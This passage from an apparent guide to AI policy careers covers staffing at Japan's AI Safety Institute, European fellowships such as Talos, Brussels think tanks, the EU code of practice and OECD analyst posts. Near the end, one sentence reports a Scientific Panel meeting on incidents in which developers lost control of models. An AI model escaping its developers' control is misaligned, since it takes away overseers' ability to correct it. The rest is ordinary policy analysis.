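Singapore's choice probably required the least new recruitment, because the government gave an existing university centre the additional role. People who want to work there apply for academic jobs and don't have to join the civil service. South Korea did something similar with a state laboratory. Canada and India also draw on universities, and can quickly get help from professors who would never leave their posts. But a professor with a grant chooses methods and publishes results on an academic timetable, while a minister may want to know within days whether a new model is dangerous, so the ministry still needs its own staff to turn the research into advice.

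Australia's institute is part of a government department, so it follows ordinary public service rules, which normally require Australian citizenship. Being in a department keeps the institute close to ministers, but the citizenship rule excludes many of the foreign researchers whom the British institute can hire.

Small institutes can learn from larger ones through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which holds technical workshops and meetings of directors. The UK coordinates the network. J-AISI (2026) listed ten members in July: the United States, the UK, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. India wasn't on the list.

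### Japan's institute and its company secondees

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is the clearest example of how secondment from companies works. It opened in February 2024 to advise the government, write guidance and develop ways of testing AI systems. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research and technology bodies take part. The staff who do the daily work are at the IPA, a public agency that promotes information technology, and formally become IPA employees.

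Suppose a Japanese electronics company lends J-AISI an engineer who tests AI products. The company and the IPA sign a secondment contract, under which the IPA pays the company for the engineer's salary at the IPA's own rates. The company presumably keeps paying the engineer and covers any difference. The engineer joins the institute's core staff and might write a guide to testing AI agents or build software to run the tests. One day a month, the engineer goes back to the company to report and hear what it needs. A specialist whom the company can't spare full-time may instead work at J-AISI two or three days a week.

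The company also benefits. J-AISI lets the engineer pass on the latest non-confidential news and promises to prioritise the company's requests for seminar speakers. The company can suggest changes to national guidance, although J-AISI decides whether to adopt them. The company can also bid for the institute's contracts, except those on the project the engineer works on.

Secondment gives J-AISI experienced engineers without it having to match private salaries or persuade them to resign from secure jobs. The engineers keep a place to return to, which matters in a country where many people still spend their careers at one large company. Secondment should also be faster than an open competition, though J-AISI hasn't published how long one takes to arrange. After nearly two years J-AISI had only 35 staff, while the British institute had about 250 and a far bigger budget. A draft government plan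 in December 2025 called for J-AISI's staff to double "immediately" from about 30, according to The Legal Wire. It is not known whether that happened.

This arrangement puts J-AISI's independence at risk. An engineer who expects to return to an AI supplier may find it awkward to recommend a test that the supplier's products would fail. The monthly visits could also give the company an early sense of which tests are coming, even if the engineer discloses nothing confidential. The same concern applies to the executive director, Akiko Murakami, who is also group chief data officer at the insurance company Sompo Holdings. In April J-AISI (2026) listed NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and Microsoft, which all sell AI products or services, among the members of its task force on testing tools.

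The risk is smaller than it would be at a regulator, because J-AISI mainly writes guidance and cannot fine anyone, and a council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety. Companies that helped to write guidance may also be more willing to follow it. But J-AISI has been working on certification for AI products, and the limit on bidding wouldn't stop a company from gaining a lot if the criteria suited what it already sells.

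Continuity is harder to maintain. When the engineer leaves, J-AISI loses someone who knows why the team rejected certain tests and which results it didn't trust. A replacement can read the guide, but it doesn't include the arguments behind it. J-AISI treats such departures as normal, and its recruitment guide calls the institute a hub on the way to the next job. That makes sense for spreading knowledge of AI safety through Japanese industry. It suits model testing less well, because testers need to compare each new model with earlier ones and remember how the earlier tests went wrong. J-AISI seems to recognise this, since its 2025 report names in-house evaluation skills among the institute's aims.

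## What do European AI policy fellowships offer, and how well do they work?

Secondment is only possible for people whose employer will lend them. Others can apply for a fellowship, a programme that trains people for a few weeks or months and often pays them to work on AI policy. The best-known one in Europe is probably the Talos Fellowship, run by the Talos Network, a German non-profit.

Training for Good, a small training organisation, launched the EU Tech Policy Fellowship in 2022. Its *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship* described a six-week study group, a week in Brussels and a placement of about three months, and said most stipends would be €1,250 to €1,750 a month. Only EU citizens could apply. Training for Good tried about seven programmes in its first year and dropped six, but kept this one and spun it off as Talos in 2024.

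### How the Talos Fellowship works

Fellows first study online for eight weeks. According to Talos Network, weekly topics in the January to March 2026 course included the risks of advanced AI, how the EU, the United States and China regulate it, and the EU's plans for its own computing infrastructure. Each fellow also writes a policy brief.

Fellows then spend a week in Brussels, where they meet officials and practise policy work in role plays. Mason-Williams (2025), in *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, recalls speakers from the AI Office and workshops on how the EU makes policy and how to pitch a proposal. He took part in spring 2025 while doing his PhD.

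Many fellows take a paid placement of four to six months, usually at a think tank. The Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* names three who joined the think tank that autumn, one to work on scenarios for the future of AI and two in its advanced AI team. Talos pays for the placements, so the think tank did not have to fund their salaries.

A Polish lawyer who had applied for the Talos fellowship in October 2025 and been chosen in December would have studied from late January, gone to Brussels in late March and worked at a think tank from April until October 2026. The AI Office's call for contract agents closed on 8 September, during her placement. She could have applied, but the fellowship would have given her no formal priority.

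Applicants to Talos fill in a form, which takes less than an hour, then do a 90-minute test task and a half-hour automated interview. Next, Talos's staff interview applicants live before making final offers. After that, hosts may hold their own interviews. If no host accepts a fellow, Talos moves that person to a training track without a placement. Anyone who would have to leave a job is therefore safer waiting for a host's answer before resigning.

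Talos no longer restricts the fellowship to EU citizens but still strongly prefers them, because many of the most important jobs in the EU institutions are open only to them.

### A programme for experienced professionals

In 2026 Talos added the AI Policy Leaders Programme, for people further into their careers. Opportunities for Youth's *Top Artificial Intelligence Safety, Governance, Security, and Policy Fellowships Open for Applications* (2026) describes two tracks. People with at least eight years' experience can get a 12-month placement that pays €5,000 a month in Brussels, adjusted for the cost of living in other cities. People with at least 12 years' experience can get training and coaching, without a placement, to work on AI governance in their current jobs.

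The online course for the autumn 2026 group took about ten hours a week for six weeks, so it could be done alongside a full-time job. It also included a week in Brussels. The job site *Opportunities Board* lists the programme with the same pay and a deadline of 6 December 2026.

Talos started the programme after its hosts suggested that a lack of experienced people was holding them back, though it acknowledged that the idea was untested. When it appealed for donations before the launch, it put the cost of a 12-month senior placement at €50,000. Pay of €5,000 a month comes to €60,000 over that period, so either the pay rose after the appeal or hosts cover part of it.

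### Other fellowships and courses

Most comparable programmes in Britain pay people to do research instead of placing them with an employer. At the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, fellows spend two weeks exploring the field and then settle on a project with a supervisor. ERA in Cambridge and Pivotal in London also support fellows through a research project with a mentor. BlueDot Impact, also in London, runs short online courses that people can take before deciding whether to leave a job.

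| Programme | Length | Pay | Output | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talos Fellowship | Eight weeks online, a week in Brussels, then a placement of 4–6 months | Paid placement; costs Talos about €20,000 for six months | Policy brief, then work for the host | About 2% (spring 2025) |
| GovAI, research track | Three months | £12,000 | Report, paper, op-ed or blog post | Unknown |
| ERA | About two months | Stipend; amount unknown | Research project | Unknown |
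| Pivotal | Nine weeks, with possible extension of up to six months | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows | Usually a paper or policy brief | About 3% |
| BlueDot courses | Days to weeks | None | Coursework | Unknown |

The Talos acceptance rate is an estimate based on the 20 fellows in the spring 2025 group and the nearly 1,000 applications that Talos Network (2024) reported for it. Mason-Williams, one of those fellows, wrote that there were "thousands" of applicants, which would make the rate lower. Pivotal's figure comes from *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026), which puts the rate at similar programmes between 1% and 5%.

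GovAI pays the most for research, at £1,000 a week. Pivotal's ordinary fellows get about £670 a week, plus £2,000 towards housing if they don't already live in London. Pivotal can also fund strong projects after the nine weeks, and accepted about 90% of extension requests in its latest group.

A research fellowship gives people work they can show an employer, which helps them get a research job at AISI or a think tank. A placement gives them a reference from a Brussels organisation and some practice dealing with officials. GovAI is a better choice than Talos for many people without EU citizenship. It can sponsor three-month visas, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. GovAI also has an applied track for people who would rather work in areas such as operations, communications or policy engagement. Applications for GovAI's summer 2027 fellowship closed on 22 November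 2026, according to Fundit's *GovAI Summer and Winter Fellowships*.

Some people may not need a fellowship. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, several heads of AI safety organisations said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship can give people with one to three years of relevant experience enough knowledge of AI to get hired, except in technical research. An official who already knows how legislation works might therefore do as well with a few weeks of evening study as with a fellowship.

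### Did 70% of Talos alumni move into AI policy?

Talos Network reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) moved into roles "directly contributing to advanced AI policy and safety". Some of them work at the EU AI Office, AISI, the OECD, think tanks and national parliaments. One alumnus co-chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Talos didn't define "relevant role" in its appeal, and it's unclear whether several former fellows' work would count. One founded a start-up working on the safety of AI chips. Mason-Williams was already doing a PhD in a centre for safe and trusted AI when he joined. He later wrote a paper on research standards for AI governance and helped to organise events for Talos alumni in London. He might count as a success, but it's hard to say that he moved into the field, since he was already working on AI safety.

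It also isn't clear whether Talos counts only the jobs that alumni hold now or any relevant job since the fellowship, including one that ended after six months. Fellows also had unequal time to find a job, from three years for those in 2022 to a few months at most for those in 2025. In the same appeal, Talos put its alumni network at more than 100 people, so it left at least 17 out of the calculation. They were probably recent fellows who hadn't had time to find work, in which case excluding them was reasonable.

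Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the nearest thing to an outside check. Clay looked at the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 62 from Talos, and estimated that about 80% of all 647 still worked in AI safety. He judged this quickly, without a formal definition, and called the result directional. He also found only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field have less reason to mention it. The 80% gives some support to Talos's claim that most of its alumni stay in the field, but it doesn't show that Talos does worse than other programmes.

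Clay also found that 12 of the 62 Talos alumni later did another fellowship. If Talos counts a second fellowship as a relevant role, its 70% includes people who are still looking for a permanent job.

A bigger problem is that selective fellowships pick people who were likely to succeed anyway, and Talos has become far more selective. In 2022 its predecessor accepted 12 of 32 applicants, or 38%. By 2025 Talos accepted about 2%, choosing fellows from hundreds of applicants through a work sample and interviews. The 83 alumni include people from both periods, so their average outcome is a poor guide to what the fellowship does for someone who gets in today.

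Several institutions can also count the same person as a success. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists Alexander Davies of AISI among its former fellows. He is presumably Xander Davies, the team leader who had been at Harvard. Harvard and ERA may both have helped him, but a count of alumni in good jobs gives each full credit.

Fellows' own accounts are some evidence that these programmes change careers. One ERA fellow from 2023 thought it "highly likely" that they wouldn't have their current job without the fellowship. Another said that ERA had fast-tracked their move into AI governance, which is a smaller effect, since starting a career a year earlier adds only a year of work. ERA chose 12 testimonials from more than 200 fellows, so they aren't typical. Satisfaction scores are no better as evidence. The first Talos fellows rated how likely they were to recommend the programme at 4.9 out of 5 on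 average, but, as Häberli and colleagues say of Pivotal's own high scores, such ratings are easy to game and don't measure impact.

In 2022, Training for Good planned to estimate what its fellows would have achieved anyway, subtract that from what they did achieve, and judge how much of the difference it had caused. It also promised an external review. A 2023 notebook on Observable, a data analysis site, sets out a plan to evaluate the 2022 programme by comparing fellows with a control group. Evaluators would score each person's job for importance and compare the groups' total scores. Because people weren't randomly assigned to the groups, the evaluators also planned to check for differences that existed before the programme.

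In late 2023 Training for Good expected to publish the results early the next year and said the early signs were very good. Talos's later appeals to donors don't include any results. Even a good evaluation of 12 fellows would have been imprecise. Talos could now learn far more by comparing its fellows with applicants who reached the final interview and narrowly missed a place. The two groups wouldn't be identical, but a small gap between them two years later would suggest that Talos mostly picks people who would have succeeded anyway.

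One reader of Talos's appeal asked whether fellows do more to reduce AI risk than the people employers would otherwise have hired. If a think tank hires a Talos fellow over an equally good candidate, the field gains little. This objection applies less to the placement itself, because a think tank that doesn't pay the fellow's salary might not otherwise have hired anyone.

### What each extra person costs

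Talos projected a budget of €2.5 million for 2026 and trains about 50 fellows a year, so it spends about €50,000 per fellow. If 70% of fellows move into relevant roles, the cost is about €71,000 for each fellow who does. If half of those fellows would have moved into such roles anyway, the cost is about €143,000 for each additional person in a relevant role.

These figures overstate the cost of the fellowship, because the budget also pays for other programmes, including the one for experienced professionals. Talos puts the direct cost of a junior placement at €20,000 and of a fellow's week in Brussels at €1,000, so each alumnus in a relevant role costs €30,000, or €60,000 if half would have found such roles anyway. But Talos also needs staff to choose 20 people from 1,000 and find hosts for them, so the real cost lies between these estimates and the earlier figures.

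The cost per additional person depends heavily on the share who would have succeeded without Talos, which nobody has measured. Based on the whole budget, the cost is €89,000 if that share is one in five and €357,000 if it is four in five.

Talos has also used a lower success rate for planning. Conrad's 2024 appeal, *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, set a target of more than 400 graduates by 2030 and more than 200 people moved into AI policy careers. If about half of graduates enter such careers, at €50,000 per graduate, each relevant career would cost about €100,000.

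Talos spends €71,000 to add one specialist. That is about a year's pay at the AI Office, since it is close to the middle of the salary range the Office was advertising in autumn 2025. The money is well spent if the specialist stays for ten years but not if they leave when their first contract ends, and Talos's figures don't show how long people stay.

### Talos's ranking in the 80,000 Hours survey

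Talos Network told donors that it ranked as the "#2 source of AI policy talent globally" in a 2025 survey of AI safety organisations by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Talos described the ranking as independent validation of its success.

80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run organisations working on AI safety and asked, among other things, how candidates could best build their skills. The published results list, "in order", the programmes that respondents mentioned more than once: BlueDot's courses, the Talos Fellowship, the MATS Program (which mostly trains technical researchers), GovAI, ERA and Pivotal.

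This is a list of recommended training for technical and policy work together, not a ranking of where employers found their staff. 80,000 Hours didn't publish the number of mentions, so second place could reflect only a handful of people. Talos may have seen unpublished results that support its version. Talos can fairly say that employers named it ahead of longer-established programmes such as GovAI's, a good result for a small organisation. But some respondents may have hosted fellows at Talos's expense, which would have given them a reason to think well of it.

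### Dependence on American funders

Most of Talos's budget has come from Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. One general support grant was for $662,378, according to Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network general support*. Coefficient Giving also gave ERA about £1.9 million for two research fellowships and a conference, according to Longterm Wiki's *ERA*. A change of priorities at one foundation could therefore shrink several programmes at once.

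In late 2024, after receiving applications for its spring group, Talos warned that its money would run out in January 2025 and that it might have to pause its work. Conrad's appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund raised nothing. The fellowship went ahead, so other donors must have helped, but applicants can't assume that a programme will still exist a year later.

Talos believes that relying on one funder is probably the main obstacle to new kinds of placement, particularly in government. Some institutions have rules against accepting staff paid entirely by a single American donor, and others worry about how it would look. A ministry that put such a fellow on its AI Act team would have to explain why an American foundation was paying someone who could read the ministry's confidential views on American companies. However, Talos hasn't named a government that refused a fellow, and says only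 that early evidence suggests the source of money matters but is "not decisive for every role".

To get around this, Talos asked new donors for €200,000, enough to place ten junior fellows in European government institutions. A ministry could then truthfully say that no American money paid its fellow's salary, but American money would still have paid for most of the selection and training. Talos expected earlier donors to provide about 80% of its 2026 budget.

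Talos has a newer donor, the Future of Life Institute, whose *Talos Network* (2026) records a grant of $129,000, roughly 4% of Talos's annual budget. The grant makes Talos a little less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but the institute is also American and campaigns for strict enforcement of the AI Act, which may make a cautious ministry more nervous. Governments could avoid the problem by paying fellows themselves and leaving Talos to find and train them, though British departments would then have to follow the usual rules on appointments.

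### Recruiting from one social network

Critics also worry that programmes like Talos draw on one social network, effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it see advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Training for Good designed the original fellowship to give effective altruists a head start in EU technology policy. It expected the movement to keep supplying good candidates, and it advertised on the movement's online forum. Some of the fellowship's first funding also came from the movement, including about $114,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *8-month programme helping ambitious graduates to launch EU policy careers*. 80,000 Hours, whose survey Talos cited as independent validation, also grew out of the movement.

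Governments may hear the same opinion from several advisers and mistake it for independent agreement. A minister might get advice from a think tank, a former fellow at the AI Office and a campaign group, all of whom took the same course or depend on the same funder. If they were all wrong about which risks matter most, few people involved would notice.

Evidence is mixed on how closed the network is today. Talos has grown from 32 applications a year to about 1,000 for a single cohort, accepts people from any subject and has advertised on EU Bubble Jobs, a job site for Brussels. Its placement hosts include the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on civil liberties. Clay found that 51 of the 62 Talos alumni listed no earlier fellowship on LinkedIn, so most seem to have come from outside the usual programmes, though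 people may leave less prestigious ones off their profiles.

On the other hand, 32% of Talos alumni did another fellowship before or after, compared with 21.5% across all nine programmes. Clay concluded that Talos was more closely tied to the other programmes than most. A reader of his analysis suggested a more innocent explanation, that some people need about six months of funding to change career and do two fellowships in a row to get it. We can't tell from either explanation how fellows first became interested in AI. Talos could help settle this by publishing how its applicants heard about the programme and how many of those it accepted came through effective altruism.

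## How do European think tanks and NGOs prepare people for government posts?

Talos fellows usually spend their placements at think tanks, organisations that study public policy and try to influence it. Think tanks and campaigning NGOs also hire junior staff directly. About 700 think tanks deal with the European Commission, and roughly a hundred of them are based in Brussels, according to *Think tanks in Brussels* (Blum, 2026), a study for the French government's planning office. Few of them work on AI risk.

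### What a junior post teaches

Think tanks and NGOs first teach people how to write for officials. A master's thesis can take 80 pages to establish that a problem exists, but an official with only days to comment on a draft already knows about the problem and wants to know which clause to change, how to reword it and which governments would object. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, describes itself in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) as a "back office" for policymakers.

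Junior staff also learn when a law can still be changed. In its work on the EU's Biotech Act, for example, CFG held a biosecurity workshop in spring 2025, later met the private office of Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis, and answered the public consultation in November. Textbooks cover the stages of EU lawmaking, but people who have worked on a law like this also know whom to call at each stage, and that an amendment is useless once an MEP's deadline has passed.

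The work continues after a law is adopted. In April 2026 a coalition including Amnesty International and the European consumer organisation BEUC wrote to the AI Office about working more closely with civil society and researchers, in a letter published by ECNL (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Drafting such a letter means finding wording that every signatory can accept, much like agreeing a position between ministries.

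Finally, junior staff become known to people who hire. Talos claims that many of its hosts have taken fellows in every group since 2022 and regard Talos as their best source of permanent staff. How much a familiar name helps in government depends on the hiring rules. An MEP can simply hire a researcher who gave a good briefing. Recruiters at the AI Office may recognise a name among the stored application forms. In a British open competition, a familiar name shouldn't count, so a think tank job helps mainly by giving the applicant better examples to write about. The Commission also offers fixed-term posts to visiting researchers, and Blum wants French ministries to do the same.

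A think tank can't teach everything an official needs. Its staff seldom handle confidential company documents, and they never have to make a policy decision and defend it to the people who lost out. Some junior jobs consist largely of organising events.

### Employers and their money

The larger Brussels think tanks have similar budgets but different sources of income. The budgets and numbers of funders in this table come from Blum, except CFG's budget, which is the amount it spent in 2025.

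| Think tank | Annual budget | Number of funders | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruegel | €7.8 million | 60 | Fees from member governments, companies and institutions |
| Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) | €6.2 million | 42 | EU institutions, often for particular projects |
| European Policy Centre (EPC) | €5.7 million | 31 | EU institutions, often for particular projects |
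| CFG | €7.3 million | 3 | Two Dutch foundations |

CEPS, founded in 1983, covers most areas of EU policy. In 2025 it worked on defence and sustainability rules, among other subjects, and strengthened its data science unit, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A junior researcher there may have to work on several subjects besides AI. This is good preparation for a general policy job but a slower way to prepare for the AI Office's safety unit.

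CFG is younger and more specialised. It set up its Brussels headquarters in 2023 and had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff in 2025, working on AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and attempts to cool the climate. It has since moved its advanced AI team into a separate foundation called Arq, led by Max Reddel, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*. Arq is therefore also worth considering for anyone hoping to take the same route as the three Talos fellows who joined CFG in October 2025.

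These jobs can be insecure. In 2025 CFG had an income of €5.58 million and drew another €1.7 million, almost a quarter of its spending, from reserves. It called this a planned use of savings and now aims to stay at its present size, so even a fellow who does well there may find no vacancy when the placement ends.

ECNL is an NGO that came to AI through civil liberties. Its staff follow the AI Act because it affects people's rights, and they often work in coalitions with other groups. Smaller specialists include SaferAI in France, which rates how well AI companies manage risk, Interface in Berlin, and The Future Society, which works on AI governance. In London, the Ada Lovelace Institute studies how AI affects people and society, while the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advises the government on extreme risks. Someone would learn more about testing models at SaferAI than at ECNL, but ECNL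 would teach them more about drafting surveillance rules.

### Outside experts and the EU code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI gave think tank staff an unusual chance to help write rules. The AI Office invited people to take part on 30 July 2024 and held the opening meeting two months later, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Participants came from AI companies, industry groups, NGOs, universities and rights holders, and divided into four working groups. The Office chose 13 independent experts from those who had volunteered to draft the code and chair the groups. Three MEPs questioned the timing and the group leaders' international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

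In each round the 13 published a draft, met the working groups and collected written comments. After the first draft, participants could question the chairs and answer polls in the week of 18 November. They also sent 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The second draft appeared on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025.

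A junior researcher at a think tank who wanted the code to say more about outside testing of models would have had about two weeks after the meeting to write replacement wording, check it with an engineer and get her director's approval. A few weeks later, she could have looked in the new draft to see whether the chairs had used any of it. With an ordinary EU law, she might have to wait years to learn the same thing.

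She would also have learned that participants didn't have equal access. Developers of general-purpose AI models had their own workshops with the chairs, in addition to the meetings everyone could attend. The Commission said this was because the code was addressed mainly to them, and it promised to share the minutes. Civil society groups complained that the drafters gave in too much to technology companies, while industry groups found the code too restrictive, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

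Some of the 13 went on to advise the AI Office. Four people named on the third draft, by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, are also listed as Scientific Panel members in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*: Markus Anderljung, Yoshua Bengio, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald. The panel warns the Office about serious risks and advises it on testing. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

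Four out of 13 is a high share, but it is weak evidence of how taking part in the code affects a career, because the AI Office chose these people for their existing expertise. Bengio was already among the most famous computer scientists in the world. Panel members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms and don't become Commission staff. Alessandro Abate, the panel member who did get a post at the Office, wasn't one of the 13. The number of other participants who later took public jobs is unknown.

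NGO staff may have a better chance of joining the Advisory Forum, a larger body that advises the Commission on the AI Act as a whole. It has 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applications, or roughly one in four, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). Members include Karolina Iwanska of ECNL. The forum is the only formal body under the Act with a guaranteed role for civil society, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). But it is only required to meet twice a year, so membership can't replace a job.

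### Four careers

Markus Anderljung, director of policy and research at GovAI, was earlier seconded to the Cabinet Office as a senior AI policy specialist, where he advised on how Britain should regulate AI, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Markus Anderljung*. He then became a vice-chair of the EU code.

Ollie Ilott's career is closer to what a new graduate might hope for. He moved from the Institute for Government to the civil service in 2017, worked on Brexit until 2020 and was running AISI by 2023. His biography doesn't mention any work on AI before AISI, so if the think tank helped him, it was probably by teaching him how government works.

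Nitarshan Rajkumar went in the other direction. He was an AI researcher in Montreal and a software engineer in San Francisco before he helped to found AISI. After leaving government he became a visiting fellow at Oxford and a vice-chair of the EU code, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. The EU could therefore, without employing him, draw on his recent experience of setting up a testing body.

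Henry de Zoete's job as Sunak's AI adviser ended when Sunak lost the general election in July 2024, and he became a senior adviser and visiting fellow at the same Oxford institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. In 2026 he returned to the civil service and then took over AISI. A research institute can keep a former adviser in the field while another party is in power, which helps the adviser and the next government but not newcomers.

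These four cases don't show how common the path is, and three of the four people already had experience that most applicants lack. A fair test would be to follow everyone who held a junior job at, say, CEPS in 2022, including those who became lobbyists or left policy.

### Can donors gain influence through staff?

Critics worry that donors and AI companies could gain influence in government through think tank staff who move there. Blum found that American sources gave at least €4 million in 2024 to 21 institutes that work on EU policy. Google was the largest private donor, giving about €1 million a year. Some donors get easier access to researchers or more visibility at events.

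Blum argues that differences in funding between subjects affect what think tanks as a group study. He doesn't accuse individual researchers of taking orders. These differences could also affect what government recruits know. If donors pay for research on AI's economic benefits and nobody pays for research on enforcement, the next applicants to the AI Office will know a lot about the first subject and little about the second, even if no donor asks anyone for a favour. A more direct danger is that a former researcher might hesitate to fine a company that had paid for their old job, or that they hoped would hire them.

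Think tanks answer this criticism in different ways. CFG takes no "primary funding" from governments or companies, and none from political parties. The EPC says it joined the EU's voluntary lobbying register in 2009 and lists every contribution above €3,000. Bruegel limits the share that any one member pays. Blum says researchers often choose a project before looking for a foundation to fund it. Donors also fund work that companies may dislike. The *2025 Annual Report* (2026) of Open Future, a European digital policy think tank, records a new grant to study how industry lobbying and investment shape AI in Europe.

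CFG avoids depending on companies by relying on a few foundations. The technology entrepreneur Steven Schuurman, one of CFG's founders, chairs its board. Blum ranked CFG 16th of 20 think tanks for the variety of its funders and Bruegel first, but Bruegel's many funders include companies that the EU regulates. Bruegel therefore seems better protected than CFG against the influence of a single donor, but less protected against that of the AI industry.

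Conflict-of-interest rules deal mainly with personal ties. Members of the Scientific Panel can't work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models, or have a contract with one, according to the European Commission (2025). They must also declare any interest that could reasonably seem to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the Commission publishes these declarations. A researcher whose think tank receives a grant from Google has no personal contract with Google, so the ban probably doesn't apply, but the researcher may have to declare the grant.

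Former Commission staff must report new jobs for two years after leaving. In Britain, the best-known rules also apply to people leaving office. When Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic, the government's watchdog, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, set conditions that limited his role (*Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*). Such conditions would not affect a young person who moves from a think tank to AISI.

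A department can ask a recruit from a think tank who funded their previous work, but the answer may be hard to check. Some Brussels think tanks name their donors without giving the amounts, and others disclose nothing. Blum recommends that France press the Belgian or European authorities for stricter disclosure rules, which would let a department check who funded a new official's earlier work before assigning them to a company's case.

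## How do people get AI policy jobs at the OECD and the United Nations?

International organisations also restrict jobs by citizenship, but they exclude different people from those the EU excludes. A British or American lawyer can't normally join the EU AI Office but can work on AI policy at the OECD in Paris. At the United Nations, eligibility for the main entry examination and for most of the sponsored junior jobs depends on nationality. The UN has also been abolishing posts.

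### The OECD's AI division and GPAI

Most of the OECD's AI policy staff work in the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Digital Technologies Division, part of its science and technology directorate. According to the OECD's *Junior Policy Analysts*, a 2025 job notice, the division helps governments apply the OECD's AI Principles and runs the OECD.AI Policy Observatory. It also supports the Working Party on AI Governance, where government delegates meet, and coordinates ONE AI, a network of outside experts with groups on AI risk and accountability, AI incidents, computing power and the future of AI.

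The Observatory's products include a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The OECD says the Observatory's staff are also preparing an index that compares countries on AI research, investment, talent, adoption and policy, with an interactive version due towards the end of 2026. An analyst on the incidents monitor might have had to decide whether a dozen news reports about the attack on Hugging Face described one incident or several, and what kind of harm to record. The same team may do both this kind of AI risk policy work and work outside that field, such as measuring how fast small firms adopt AI. The division's headcount is unknown.

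GPAI began in 2020 with a small secretariat at the OECD and centres of expertise in Montreal and Paris. A third centre, in Tokyo, came later. The centres ran projects for GPAI's experts but belonged to their hosts: a Canadian non-profit, the French computing institute Inria and a Japanese state laboratory. The centres' employees therefore did not become OECD staff when GPAI joined the OECD's AI work in July 2024. By 2025 the Observatory in Paris was supporting GPAI, and junior OECD analysts were helping to organise its meetings, so OECD vacancies are the first place to look for GPAI work. It is unclear how many people the centres still employ on GPAI projects, and any jobs there would follow their hosts' hiring rules.

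### Several analyst jobs from one notice

The AI division used the 2025 notice, which closed on 31 August, to fill several junior analyst posts. The analysts would study national AI laws, incident reporting and ways of holding companies accountable, draft reports, and organise meetings of officials and experts. An analyst might compare how ten countries make companies report serious incidents, then attend a meeting where some of the delegates object to how the report describes their countries.

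Applicants needed a postgraduate degree and two years' experience in policy analysis. Those who passed the initial screening might have a video-recorded interview, an assessment based on the job (for a drafting job, probably a written exercise) and panel interviews. The OECD could also keep good candidates in a pool for similar posts, so someone who narrowly missed one job might get another without applying again.

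Under the notice, the OECD would decide the type of contract only when it made an offer, and it could appoint someone one grade below the advertised level. An applicant with a permanent job elsewhere couldn't know in advance whether the OECD post would last two years or a whole career. Contract agents at the AI Office, by contrast, know about the six-year limit from the start.

The salary started at €5,902 a month, or about €70,800 a year, plus allowances for those eligible, and was free of French income tax. A British policy adviser at senior executive officer grade earns less than that even before tax. Some American, Canadian and Japanese citizens may owe income tax on an OECD salary, according to *Staff categories*, a page from the IEA, the energy agency attached to the OECD. The OECD's *Junior Policy Analyst*, a May 2026 notice for similar posts outside AI, listed a starting salary of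 €6,008 a month, about 2% more.

Citizens of OECD or GPAI members could apply for the AI posts. GPAI's members include India, Brazil and Singapore, which don't belong to the OECD, so this rule made far more people eligible than the OECD's usual one. The OECD's *Technical Analyst* (2023) notice for the AI Observatory, published before GPAI joined, limited applications to citizens of OECD countries.

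| Post | Monthly salary | Length | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical analyst, AI Observatory (2023) | €2,740–€4,100 | 12 months, renewable | OECD citizens |
| Junior policy analyst, AI (2025) | From €5,902 | Decided when the OECD makes an offer | OECD or GPAI citizens |
| Young Associate, data governance (2026) | €3,886 | Two years | OECD citizens |

Pay in the table also varies widely by grade. The technical analyst at the bottom of the 2023 range earned less than half of what a junior policy analyst earned in 2025. The notices don't include the number of applicants, the number of people the OECD hired or how long hiring took.

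### Young Associates, expert groups and sponsored placements

The Young Associates Programme is for people who have just finished a first degree. According to the OECD's *Young Associate 2026-28*, applicants for the group that started in September 2026 had to graduate between 1 January 2025 and 1 September 2026 and apply by 14 December 2025. The OECD rejected anyone who had started or finished a master's degree.

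That notice was for the data governance and privacy division, which works with other parts of the OECD on AI. An associate there would mostly clean and analyse data and build charts for delegates. The OECD describes the programme as a first job for people who plan to do postgraduate study, so an associate should expect to leave after two years. The usual nationality rule applies, so an Indian computer science graduate couldn't apply, although she could have applied for the AI analyst posts after a master's degree and two years of relevant work.

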